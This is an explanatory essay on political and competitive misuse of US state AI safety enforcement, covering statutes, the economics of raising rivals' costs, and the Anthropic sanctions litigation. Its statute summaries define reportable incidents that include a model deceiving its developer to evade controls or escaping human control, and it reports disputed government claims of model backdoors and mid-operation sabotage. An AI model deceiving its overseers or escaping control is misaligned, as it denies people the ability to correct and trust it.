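# Selective enforcement of AI safety law as a weapon between rival firms

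## What selective enforcement means and who enforces AI safety law

Selective enforcement means applying a law to some violators but not to others in a similar position. A traffic officer who stops one speeding car in ten does this, and few people object unless the officer chose the car for a bad reason, such as a grudge against the driver. The same problem arises with AI law, which in the United States is mostly state law enforced by state attorneys general. They decide which AI companies to investigate. The companies have a stake in these decisions because they compete with one another, and some of them, or their executives and investors, also spend money on politics. A company can complain to an attorney general about a rival, and a politician or donor can press for action against an enemy or leniency toward a friend. Critics call the result weaponization, meaning that an official action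 serves to hurt its target rather than to enforce the law, but some of the cases they criticize are sound.

### The office and the path of a case

A US state's attorney general is its chief law officer. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, according to Ballotpedia's *What are the responsibilities of state attorneys general?* Governors appoint five, and Maine's legislature and Tennessee's supreme court choose theirs. An elected attorney general has reason to care how a case will look to voters as well as whether it is strong.

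*What Attorneys General Do*, a guide from the National Association of Attorneys General, lists both advising state agencies and legislatures and representing the public interest among the duties of state attorneys general. Criminal work is a small part of the job in most states. The office includes the local prosecutors only in Alaska, Delaware and Rhode Island, according to Lama's *State Attorneys General* (2019). Attorneys general usually act against companies through civil suits.

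A case normally begins with information from outside, such as a customer's complaint, a news report, an employee's tip or a competitor's letter. No judge takes part at this stage, and an office can ignore most complaints without giving a reason. A company often first receives a public letter, which has no legal force. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) and other technology companies about the safety of children who use AI chatbots. That December, 42 of them demanded that 13 companies test their chatbots for safety and issue warnings, according to *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers* (Weaver, Cease and Kromm, 2026).

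An investigative subpoena, which some states call a civil investigative demand, carries more weight. An attorney general can use one to demand documents or answers before filing suit and without asking a judge. The office cannot itself punish a refusal. It has to ask a state court to order compliance, and the company faces sanctions only if it defies that order. Lawyers call such a subpoena "non-self-executing". In practice, most companies negotiate over its scope.

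Since the spring of 2026, some recipients of state subpoenas have been able to challenge them in federal court before a state court orders them to comply. New Jersey's attorney general had demanded donor information from First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious nonprofit that counsels pregnant women and does not provide abortions. On April 29, 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled 9–0 that the group could sue in federal court because the demand had already injured its First Amendment rights, as King & Spalding's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) explains. The American Civil Liberties Union, which supports abortion rights, backed the group on the constitutional point, Newsday reported. The justices decided only who may go to federal court and left open whether the subpoena was valid, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Supreme Court Paves the Way for State Investigatory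 Subpoena Challenges*. The ruling would probably help an AI company most against a subpoena about its political giving or advocacy, and much less against a demand for safety test records.

An investigation ends when the office drops it, settles or sues. The office can drop it without going to a judge. If the office settles before suing, the settlement is often a signed agreement with the company, although some states require the office to file it in court. Once a suit is pending, a judge usually enters the settlement as a judgment. Weaver and colleagues record that Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement in July 2025 with a student loan lender over its use of AI and other practices.

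The attorney general can file a suit without anyone's permission, but needs the court for almost everything after that. In a land-sales case that reached the Supreme Court of California, the attorney general and a county district attorney accused the sellers of misleading buyers. They asked for an injunction (an order to stop), civil penalties, and restitution for the buyers, all of which only a court could grant.

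By the time a judge looks at the evidence, the target may have paid its lawyers for a year, handed over internal documents and faced press coverage. An attorney general who wanted to hurt a company could therefore do much of the damage without winning anything.

### Two bodies of law

Attorneys general bring AI cases on two legal bases. The older is consumer protection law, the state law against unfair or deceptive business practices, which can cover an AI product without mentioning AI. For example, a company that advertises a chatbot as safe for children when it is not may have deceived its customers. Several states sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on this kind of allegation in 2026. California's attorney general published advisories on how existing state law applies to AI as early as January 2025.

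Attorneys general often share the power to enforce consumer protection law. For example, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0317*, a bill on the disclosure of AI in commercial messages, treats a violation as a breach of the state's consumer fraud act. This would let the attorney general, county prosecutors (called State's Attorneys) and people who suffered actual damage sue.

The newer basis is a set of safety statutes from three states, written for the companies that train the most capable models. California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York followed with the RAISE Act, then rewrote it in early 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026,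 according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, the Daily Herald reported, and it passed the state House unanimously.

The three statutes share most of their definitions. A frontier developer is a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The laws target catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable danger that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The danger counts only if the model contributes by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

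Companies must report a "critical safety incident", a term that covers four events:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a company loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

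A chatbot that gives one teenager dangerous advice would usually fall outside all four, so consumer protection law still covers most everyday complaints.

The table draws on the texts of the California Legislature's *SB 53*, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (which contains the rewritten RAISE Act), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
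|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties of large developers | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use; make no false statements about catastrophic risk | The same, plus a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the state's costs | The same, plus a yearly disclosure statement, a fee and a yearly independent audit |
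| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that it happened, or from having facts enough for a reasonable belief | 72 hours from having facts enough for a reasonable belief |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
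| Who may sue for the penalty | Attorney general only | Attorney general; no private suits | Attorney general only |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |

All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also preserve consumers' existing remedies, since the new duties add to other law. An attorney general can therefore use both the new laws and existing law against the same company. Federal law could still preempt, or override, some of this state law.

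The penalties are small for the companies concerned. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the original version allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, which the rewrite cut to $1 million and $3 million. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company that has to pay it. By contrast, Texas settled data privacy claims against Google for $1.375 billion in May 2025. For a frontier developer, the document demands, the publicity and any accompanying consumer protection claim are therefore likely to be a greater burden than the penalty.

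Some details of the statutes affect who can influence a case. Each state must set up a channel through which "a member of the public" can report a critical safety incident. The report must give the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the model was in internal use. No statute requires the person reporting to disclose a commercial interest, so a competitor's employee could file a report. In New York, reports go first to the Department of Financial Services, which must consider passing them to the attorney general but doesn't have to pass them on, so the attorney general may depend on another office for evidence. In Illinois, reports go directly to the attorney general, and penalties go into a fund in the attorney general's name, which gives the office a small financial interest in bringing cases.

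With two exceptions, only the attorney general can enforce the safety statute, including against a company that hides an incident or makes a false safety claim. In New York and Illinois, the agency that runs the program can fine a company $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, for failing to file its disclosure statement. In California, an employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger can sue.

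### Why offices choose, and on what grounds

No office can pursue every violation. The Illinois legislature approved $85.7 million for its attorney general in fiscal year 2026, a 22 percent increase, according to Gibson Dunn's *The Rise of the State Attorneys General* (2026). That money pays for the state's other legal work as well as consumer cases. Democratic attorneys general have also spent heavily on fighting the Trump administration, with at least 115 cases since January 2025. California led or co-led 32 of the 70 such cases that Gibson Dunn reviewed.

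Consumer protection law covers so many businesses that an office must pass over most possible violations. Only a handful of companies are large enough to face penalties under the safety statutes, so an office could in principle watch them all. But with so few firms, each choice of whom to sue visibly benefits the others. A suit against one of half a dozen frontier developers may send customers to the rest, whereas a suit against one car dealer in a thousand has little effect on the other 999.

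Politics openly shapes which subjects attorneys general pursue. Democrats have made pricing practices a priority, and Republicans have gone after corporate diversity programs and environmental investing, according to Gibson Dunn. Both parties pursue AI and child safety online. An attorney general can pursue a party's priority through ordinary consumer law. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sent civil investigative demands to two proxy advisers, firms that recommend to shareholders how to vote. In May 2026 he sued one of them for allegedly presenting its advice as objective while it put environmental and social goals ahead of shareholders' returns. Nebraska, Iowa and West Virginia filed parallel suits the same day. Although the subject was a Republican cause, the legal claim was ordinary deception, which has to be proved with evidence. Voters can reasonably expect an attorney general to pursue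 the subjects of the campaign. Enforcement becomes a problem when the office picks a target because of who it is and passes over others that did the same thing.

An enforcement office can choose a target on several grounds, some better than others. The best is the severity of the harm, because the law exists to prevent harm. Strength of evidence is nearly as good, since a weak case wastes money that could fund a strong one. But relying on it can lead offices to target more open companies, since a company that publishes detailed safety reports may give investigators more evidence than a secretive one does.

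Publicity is harder to judge as a motive. A suit against a famous company warns the whole industry and also puts the attorney general on television. Both effects may have motivated the suit, and an outsider can rarely tell which mattered more.

A rival-prompted case is an investigation or suit that a competitor of the target requested, supplied with evidence, paid for or helped to draft. The term describes where a case came from, not why the office took it up. A competitor may know the industry well enough to spot a real violation, and an office that checks the tip and would have acted on the same facts from any other source has done nothing improper. The office acts improperly if it takes the case *because* the competitor will benefit.

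A patron-directed case is an investigation or sanction that a politician or donor steers toward an enemy or away from a friend. The ground for such a case is improper by definition. Steering a case away from a friend leaves the least trace. An office that drops a matter as a favor sends no subpoena and files nothing in court, so there is no order to contest and often no document for a reporter to find. Patron-directed cases can overlap with those driven by a competitor, since the target's competitor may also be a donor.

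Motive and merit are separate questions, and crossing them gives four cases.

| Merits of the case | Motive | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Proper | A developer conceals a serious incident past the deadline. The office sues because the danger was grave and the documents prove it. | Ordinary enforcement |
| Unsound | Proper | The office honestly believes that a developer broke its own safety framework, but the records show that it complied. | A mistake, which a court can correct by dismissing the suit |
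| Unsound | Improper | The office demands years of documents on a flimsy allegation because a donor wants the company hurt. | Abuse; a court can reject the claim, though perhaps after the target has borne the cost |
| Sound | Improper | A developer conceals a serious incident. The office sues because a donor wants the company hurt, and ignores the same offense by the donor's company. | A real violator pays, and a favored one does not |

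The last row is the hard case. Suppose that two large developers, Alder and Birch, each learn of a critical safety incident in New York and report it ten days later, a week past the deadline. Birch's biggest investor, a major donor to the attorney general, asks for an investigation of Alder. The attorney general finds the late report and sues. The court has to decide whether Alder reported on time, which it did not, and how severe the violation was. Nothing in the penalty section of the RAISE Act depends on why the attorney general investigated Alder.

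If a judge dismissed the suit because of the donor's role, a company that concealed a danger for a week would escape a penalty. If the suit goes ahead, the donor will have obtained a penalty for a competitor while Birch goes unpunished. The problem is the failure to sue Birch, and under New York's statute only the attorney general, who declined to sue, could bring that case. California or Illinois might act if Birch also broke that state's law, though a report on the tenth day would have met California's fifteen-day limit.

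## The view that safety law gives firms a weapon against rivals

In the last example, Birch could have gotten Alder investigated without a donor by sending the attorney general a file on Alder's late report. Economists have studied moves like this since the early 1980s, mostly in antitrust. They start from the idea that a company can gain when its competitors' costs rise, much as it gains when its own costs fall. Applied to AI safety law, the argument is that companies will use the law against each other whenever a complaint costs less than the business it brings in.

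### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman, gave the idea its first formal model. It compared two ways of hurting a competitor. One is predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until the competitor gives up, then raises prices to recover the money. This is risky because a large company loses money faster than its smaller victim and may never recover it. The other is to raise the competitor's costs. The competitor then produces less, and the company can profit right away by taking its customers or raising prices, even if the competitor stays in business.

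Salop and Scheffman listed several ways a company can raise its rivals' costs. It can persuade suppliers to refuse a competitor, or start an advertising race in which a less efficient competitor has to spend more to keep up. They noted that it can also use the government, because a mandatory product standard may shut out competitors and cost the company behind it almost nothing.

Their model has one dominant company that sets the price and many small competitors that follow it. The strategy pays if it lets the dominant company raise its price by more than its own average cost, without selling any less. That gives the condition

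ΔAC < ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × ε_s))

ΔAC is the rise in the dominant company's average cost, and ΔMC is the rise in what it costs competitors to produce one more unit. σ is the dominant company's market share, and the elasticities ε and ε_s measure how strongly buyers and the small competitors respond to price. If the dominant company has half the market, ε is 0.5 and ε_s is 1, the right-hand side is half of ΔMC. If competitors' costs then rise by $1 a unit, the strategy is profitable for the dominant company as long as its own average cost rises by less than 50 cents. If buyers hardly react to price and ε is 0.1, the limit rises to about 83 cents.

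A company might even support a rule that raises its own costs as much as its competitors'. Salop and Scheffman showed that an equal cost increase can raise profits across an industry if something keeps new companies out, buyers have few alternatives, and the cost of producing an extra unit rises by more than the average cost does.

Critics thought that theories like this one could make ordinary competition look sinister. *Turning Back the Antitrust Clock*, published in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*, criticized "elaborate models" of how companies might use advertising or product quality against rivals. Companies also improve both to win customers. Krattenmaker and Salop (1986), in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, offered courts a way to tell harmful exclusion from ordinary competition, which was to ask whether the conduct significantly raises competitors' costs and, if so, whether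 this gives the company power over price. If customers move from one AI company to another, the conduct may have raised a competitor's costs significantly without giving the company that power. Consumers may then be no worse off, even though one company has gained at another's expense.

### Using the government to do it

Baumol and Ordover (1985), in *Use of Antitrust to Subvert Competition*, argued that companies could use antitrust law to suppress competition. A company suffers when a competitor becomes more efficient and cuts its prices, so it has good reason to complain about the conduct that helps consumers. If a merger will lead to higher prices, for example, other companies in the industry can raise theirs too and have little cause to object. They have much more cause if the merger will produce a stronger competitor with lower prices.

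American antitrust law also lets a successful private plaintiff collect three times its losses. *Private Antitrust Enforcement*, another article in *Regulation*, describes critics' concern that this encourages nuisance suits aimed at a large settlement. An AI company that complains to an attorney general can't collect such a payment, because any penalty goes to the state, so its reward has to come from the market. But the state pays for the investigation and any suit.

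In a 2005 article, "Cheap Exclusion", Krattenmaker and three colleagues at the Federal Trade Commission urged antitrust enforcers to look for low-cost ways of excluding competitors that bring consumers no benefit, including the misuse of government processes. The commission had recently brought such a case against the oil company Unocal, alleging that it told California regulators anyone could use its research on cleaner gasoline for free while it pursued patents on the results. The state wrote a fuel standard that overlapped with the patents, and other refiners faced royalty claims. Unocal stopped enforcing the patents under a 2005 settlement.

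A fuel standard adds to the cost of every gallon, but a legal defense costs about the same whether the target of an investigation has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so it gives the target no direct reason to charge more. Older work dealt mainly with costs that rise with output, and Hviid and Olczak extend the theory to fixed costs in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*. An investigation would have to harm a company in other ways. The company might delay a product, invest less or lose customers.

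### From complaint to lost business

The process would begin with a company that understands its competitor's products and safety claims better than any state lawyer does. The company would hire a law firm to write up the evidence, match it to the state's statutes and list the documents that would settle the question. This would save the attorney general's office months of work, so the office would be more likely to pursue the complaint than others that need far more effort to develop. Hollywood studios gave Mississippi's attorney general this kind of help in a campaign against Google.

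If the office issues a subpoena, the target starts paying for lawyers and document searches. Its engineers and executives also spend time preparing answers, and the company may hold back a new model until the lawyers have reviewed it. Some of the documents may later come out in court.

Customers and investors can react before the office finds anything. A hospital choosing between two similar AI systems may prefer the supplier that is not under investigation. A company selling shares to the public has to disclose serious legal risks, and Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning very large stock offerings for 2026. If the office later drops the matter, that news may get much less attention than the subpoena did.

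The process can fail at any of these points. Most importantly, customers can't react to an investigation they don't know about. A complainant therefore has a reason to publicize it, though publicity also makes it easier to find out who complained.

### When a complaint pays

Suppose that Birch spends $0.5 million on a petition asking the attorney general to investigate Alder. If the office opens an investigation, customers will move from Alder to Birch, and their business will be worth $20 million in profit to Birch. The petition pays if

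(increase in the chance of an investigation) × $20 million > $0.5 million

The increase therefore has to be more than 2.5 percentage points. If there was a 5 percent chance that the office would investigate Alder anyway, the petition only has to raise that chance above 7.5 percent.

Birch's calculation doesn't depend on whether Alder broke the law. Birch gets the $20 million when customers learn of the investigation, so it comes out ahead even if the office finds no violation. But a well-founded complaint is more likely to persuade the office, so Birch would do best to report a real violation if it can find one. That would give the attorney general useful information, though Birch will still keep quiet about its own violations.

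The figures are invented, but not large for this industry. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year. At that rate, $20 million is less than three hours of revenue. Half a million dollars is about a third of the $1.56 million Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to Michigan Public.

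The simple calculation leaves out several costs to Birch. For example, someone may reveal that Birch was behind the complaint, which could put off customers and employees. If the chance of this is 25 percent and the damage would be $10 million, the expected cost is $2.5 million, five times the price of the petition.

Alder may also file a complaint of its own. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that it does, that the complaint would raise the chance of an investigation of Birch by 10 percentage points, and that an investigation would cost Birch $30 million. That adds $1.5 million to Birch's expected costs.

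Finally, the investigation may lead the office to interpret a duty more strictly for every firm. If Birch then has to spend $8 million to comply, its gain from a successful petition falls from $20 million to $12 million.

| What Birch takes into account | Expected cost | Gain if the office investigates | Increase in chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The petition alone | $0.5 million | $20 million | 2.5 points |
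| Plus the risk of exposure | $3 million | $20 million | 15 points |
| Plus a counter-complaint | $4.5 million | $20 million | 22.5 points |
| Plus a stricter rule for everyone | $4.5 million | $12 million | 37.5 points |

With all three included, the petition needs 15 times as much influence over the office as it needed at first. If the stricter rule cost Birch more than $20 million, no petition would be profitable.

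The risk of exposure is the easiest of these drawbacks to avoid. Birch can use the states' public reporting channels without declaring its interest, or work through a trade group or a nonprofit. Birch would also face little legal risk, since the First Amendment protects most petitions to the government, including self-interested ones.

### Why AI safety law is a likely field for this

Vague duties make a complaint easier to write. Some duties in the new statutes are precise, such as the deadline for reporting an incident. Others require judgment, for example about whether a model's deception shows a "materially higher" catastrophic risk, or whether a company has followed its own safety framework. Frameworks can be long and their promises general. If Alder has promised "adequate safeguards" before each release, Birch's safety team could easily write ten pages on why the latest safeguards were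 inadequate. The argument might lose in court, but it only has to raise enough suspicion for a subpoena.

Fixed compliance costs fall hardest on smaller companies. If a safety framework, regular reports and a yearly audit cost $12 million, that is 2 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $600 million a year and 0.02 percent for one that earns $60 billion. Companies just over the $500 million revenue threshold therefore have the most to fear. An investigation adds another fixed cost, which a larger company can bear more easily.

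The small number of companies also strengthens the incentive to petition against a rival. If four competitors shared Alder's lost business equally, each would gain $5 million from an investigation, and Birch's petition would have to raise the chance of one by 10 percentage points to cover its cost. The other three would benefit without paying. If Birch were Alder's only serious competitor, it would gain the whole $20 million. The leading AI companies also know one another's technology well, and they already spend heavily on politics, including election campaigns.

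Some of the same features should discourage complaints. In a small industry, the target can often guess who complained, and vague duties give it plenty to complain about in return. Two companies of similar size and openness might well leave each other alone. A company has less reason to hold back when it has less to lose, for example because its revenue is below the threshold or because it publishes too little for a competitor to find much to complain about.

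### The charge against Anthropic

A related accusation is that firms shape safety law to their own advantage, which is a form of regulatory capture. On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that Sacks was responding to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading.

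Sacks returned to the subject in August 2026, after leaving that post. He argued that a federal AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", where models would wait for approval while China went ahead without such limits. As Kahn describes the charge, Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has made a broader version of the argument. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, called bad government policy the biggest threat to startups. Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, discussed New York's RAISE Act on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*. He favors regulating harmful uses of AI over regulating its development, partly to keep regulation from entrenching the largest companies. These arguments concern the industry as a whole, whereas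 Sacks singled out Anthropic.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Sacks a week after the first post, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He pointed to SB 53's exemption for smaller companies and wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He also wrote that tens of thousands of startups are Anthropic's customers, so "damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us". He said Anthropic would prefer a single federal standard but did not think the country could wait for Congress. In August 2026 he said that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favor smaller ones.

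The exemption is a good answer for most startups. Small developers that train frontier models still have to report incidents in California, but only large ones face the statute's penalties. The point about customers is weaker, because although startups that build on Claude are customers, those that train their own large models are competitors.

Economic arguments also give each side some support. Amodei himself says that the cost of computing power tends to concentrate the industry, and where entry is difficult, even a rule that binds every firm can help established companies. But SB 53 mostly requires documents and reports, which are fixed costs that hardly change the cost of serving one more customer, so the price effect in Salop and Scheffman's model should be small. Kahn accepts that large companies comply more cheaply, but he thinks the public gains more than it loses, and notes that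 San Francisco regulates restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000 of them.

The charge is harder to dismiss for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026, critics accused Anthropic of quietly lobbying to restrict them, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic*. Amodei denied that the company had ever called for a ban. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, as Capital Brief reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei denies call to ban open weight models*. The same test could still burden open developers more, because they cannot take back released weights if a problem turns up later. But that is also a reason to test open models carefully before release, so evidence that a rule gives some firms a commercial advantage does not settle whether it is a good rule.

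The accusers have interests of their own. Andreessen Horowitz invests in OpenAI, Michigan Public reported, and Marc Andreessen sits on the board of Meta, according to Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026). White House officials and senior Republican congressional aides regularly call the firm first about AI policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026). But Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data company Palantir and owns part of Anthropic, also warned in September 2026 that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI favored could create an oligopoly, as Open Magazine reported in *AI Safety or Market Control?*.

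In October 2026 Anthropic faced nearly the opposite complaint, after *Politico* published a draft federal AI bill that the company had shared with congressional offices. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Like Sacks, Hashim thought that Anthropic was putting its business first, but he thought it wanted lighter rules. The draft is evidence against the idea that Anthropic wants the heaviest possible rules to burden its competitors, though the company may still prefer rules that it can meet more cheaply than others can.

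The draft would also have overridden some state law. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended common federal standards for incident reporting and disclosure of safety tests in a reply that Mowshowitz (2026) criticized in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. If federal standards replaced state rules in those areas, an AI company would have fewer state duties to cite in a complaint about a competitor.

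## The view that the danger lies with politicians, not competitors

On this view, officials who punish critics and spare friends are a larger threat than competitors, because a competitor has to persuade an official to act against a rival, while an official can act without persuading anyone. When Birch petitioned against Alder, it risked exposure and a counter-complaint. A politician who dislikes Alder risks less, because the politician spends public money and sells no product that Alder could complain about. The politician can also protect a friendly company from the law, which no competitor can do directly.

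When a government drops a supplier, the work goes to another company, which may not have asked for it. So people who hold this view expect some rivals to benefit from political punishment, and do not treat the benefit as proof that a rival was behind it.

The main evidence comes from the Trump administration's sanctions on Anthropic in February and March 2026. *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026), written for the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute, criticized officials who make flimsy security allegations against businesses and attack them on social media. The libertarian Cato Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union were among the groups that backed Anthropic in court (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

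### Two limits on Claude

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in her August 27, 2026 order in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

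Anthropic's terms for the department always ruled out two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used the model.

In the fall of 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

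On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so the department's demand applied to other suppliers as well as Anthropic. A buyer can insist on such a clause and use another seller if the first refuses, and Judge Lin accepted that the department was free to choose its AI supplier. Anthropic sued over the steps the department took beyond choosing another supplier.

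### The ultimatum and the sanctions

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its affiliates and every other agency. Hegseth also said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without limits.

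Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media. Over the following days the administration took three measures:

- Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the military and some others to phase it out.
- Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".
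- On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate statutes, which excluded it from certain defense work.

Hours after the Pentagon said it would sever ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply it with AI. In a memo to Anthropic staff, which The Information published, Amodei called the agreement's safety protections "safety theater". He wrote that the government disfavored Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had backed AI regulation and had kept to its limits.

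The timing supports the claim that rivals benefit from political punishment, but it doesn't show that OpenAI asked for the sanctions, and Judge Lin did not find that it had. Acting in their personal capacities, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Amodei's memo also partly supports an innocent explanation. If OpenAI's protections meant as little as he said, the Pentagon had found a supplier that accepted the terms Anthropic refused, which is an ordinary reason to prefer it. That reason does not explain why the government also told other companies to stop dealing with Anthropic.

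### The four-page memorandum

The government's entire rationale for the designation was in a four-page memorandum dated March 2, the first business day after the social media posts. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote it. Under the department's rules, a different official, the under secretary for intelligence, was supposed to assess the risk.

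Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. He described the model as a black box that might contain backdoors. He wrote that Anthropic became an unacceptable risk by insisting on its terms, demanding a role in approving operations and questioning the use of Claude in an active operation. He also wrote that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

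Judge Lin found little evidence for these claims. Michael himself later said the "approval role" referred to a December meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. The questioning was a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. Before the sanctions, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

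The government then backed away from its most alarming claim. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. On March 17 Michael still told the court that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His second declaration, a week later, omitted that claim. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version.

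But the department tests each version before use and decides when to install it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of what the company had said in public.

Michael and other officials acted in ways that did not fit well with a fear of sabotage. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports indicated that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

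### The test for retaliation

To prove that the government had retaliated against its speech, Anthropic had to show that the speech was constitutionally protected, that the government's response would deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking again, and that the speech was a substantial motivating factor in that response. If Anthropic proved all this, the government could still win by showing that it would have taken the same action anyway, not merely that it could have.

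The government said that the case involved a contract negotiation and no protected speech. Judge Lin disagreed, because Anthropic had been arguing in public about how far the government should use advanced AI. The government did not dispute that the sanctions would deter others. For evidence of motive, Lin relied on Hegseth's attacks on Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology", and on the memorandum's repeated references to the company's public statements. Officials had also announced the punishment before they began the formal process that was supposed to justify it.

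The government's best reply was that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause silently. Judge Lin rejected this argument for two reasons. First, the government's lawyers had said that Anthropic might secretly alter its model regardless of the contract's terms, so accepting the clause would not have removed the stated danger. Second, the department had worked under the two limits for two years without recording a supply chain concern.

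Courts apply a test that gives the government more latitude over the speech of its own employees and contractors. Judge Lin held that this test did not apply because officials had gone far beyond ending a contract and tried to control what other companies did. She added that the government would have lost under that test too.

### What each side won

Judge Lin decided the case on summary judgment, without a trial, because the important facts were not in dispute. Anthropic won most of the case, but not all of it.

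| Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The sanctions punished protected speech (First Amendment) | Anthropic won |
| The government gave no proper notice or chance to respond first (Fifth Amendment) | Anthropic won |
| Hegseth had no power to stop military contractors from dealing with Anthropic | Anthropic won; the government conceded that no statute allowed the order |
| The designation broke the procurement statute and was arbitrary | Anthropic won |
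| Agencies acted without legal authority when they dropped Claude | Anthropic won against nine departments and agencies, including War, Treasury and State; the government won for five, including Commerce and NASA, because their steps were not shown to be final |
| The president exceeded his own constitutional powers | The government won |

The government also won every claim against four bodies that took no part in the sanctions, including the Federal Reserve Board and the Social Security Administration.

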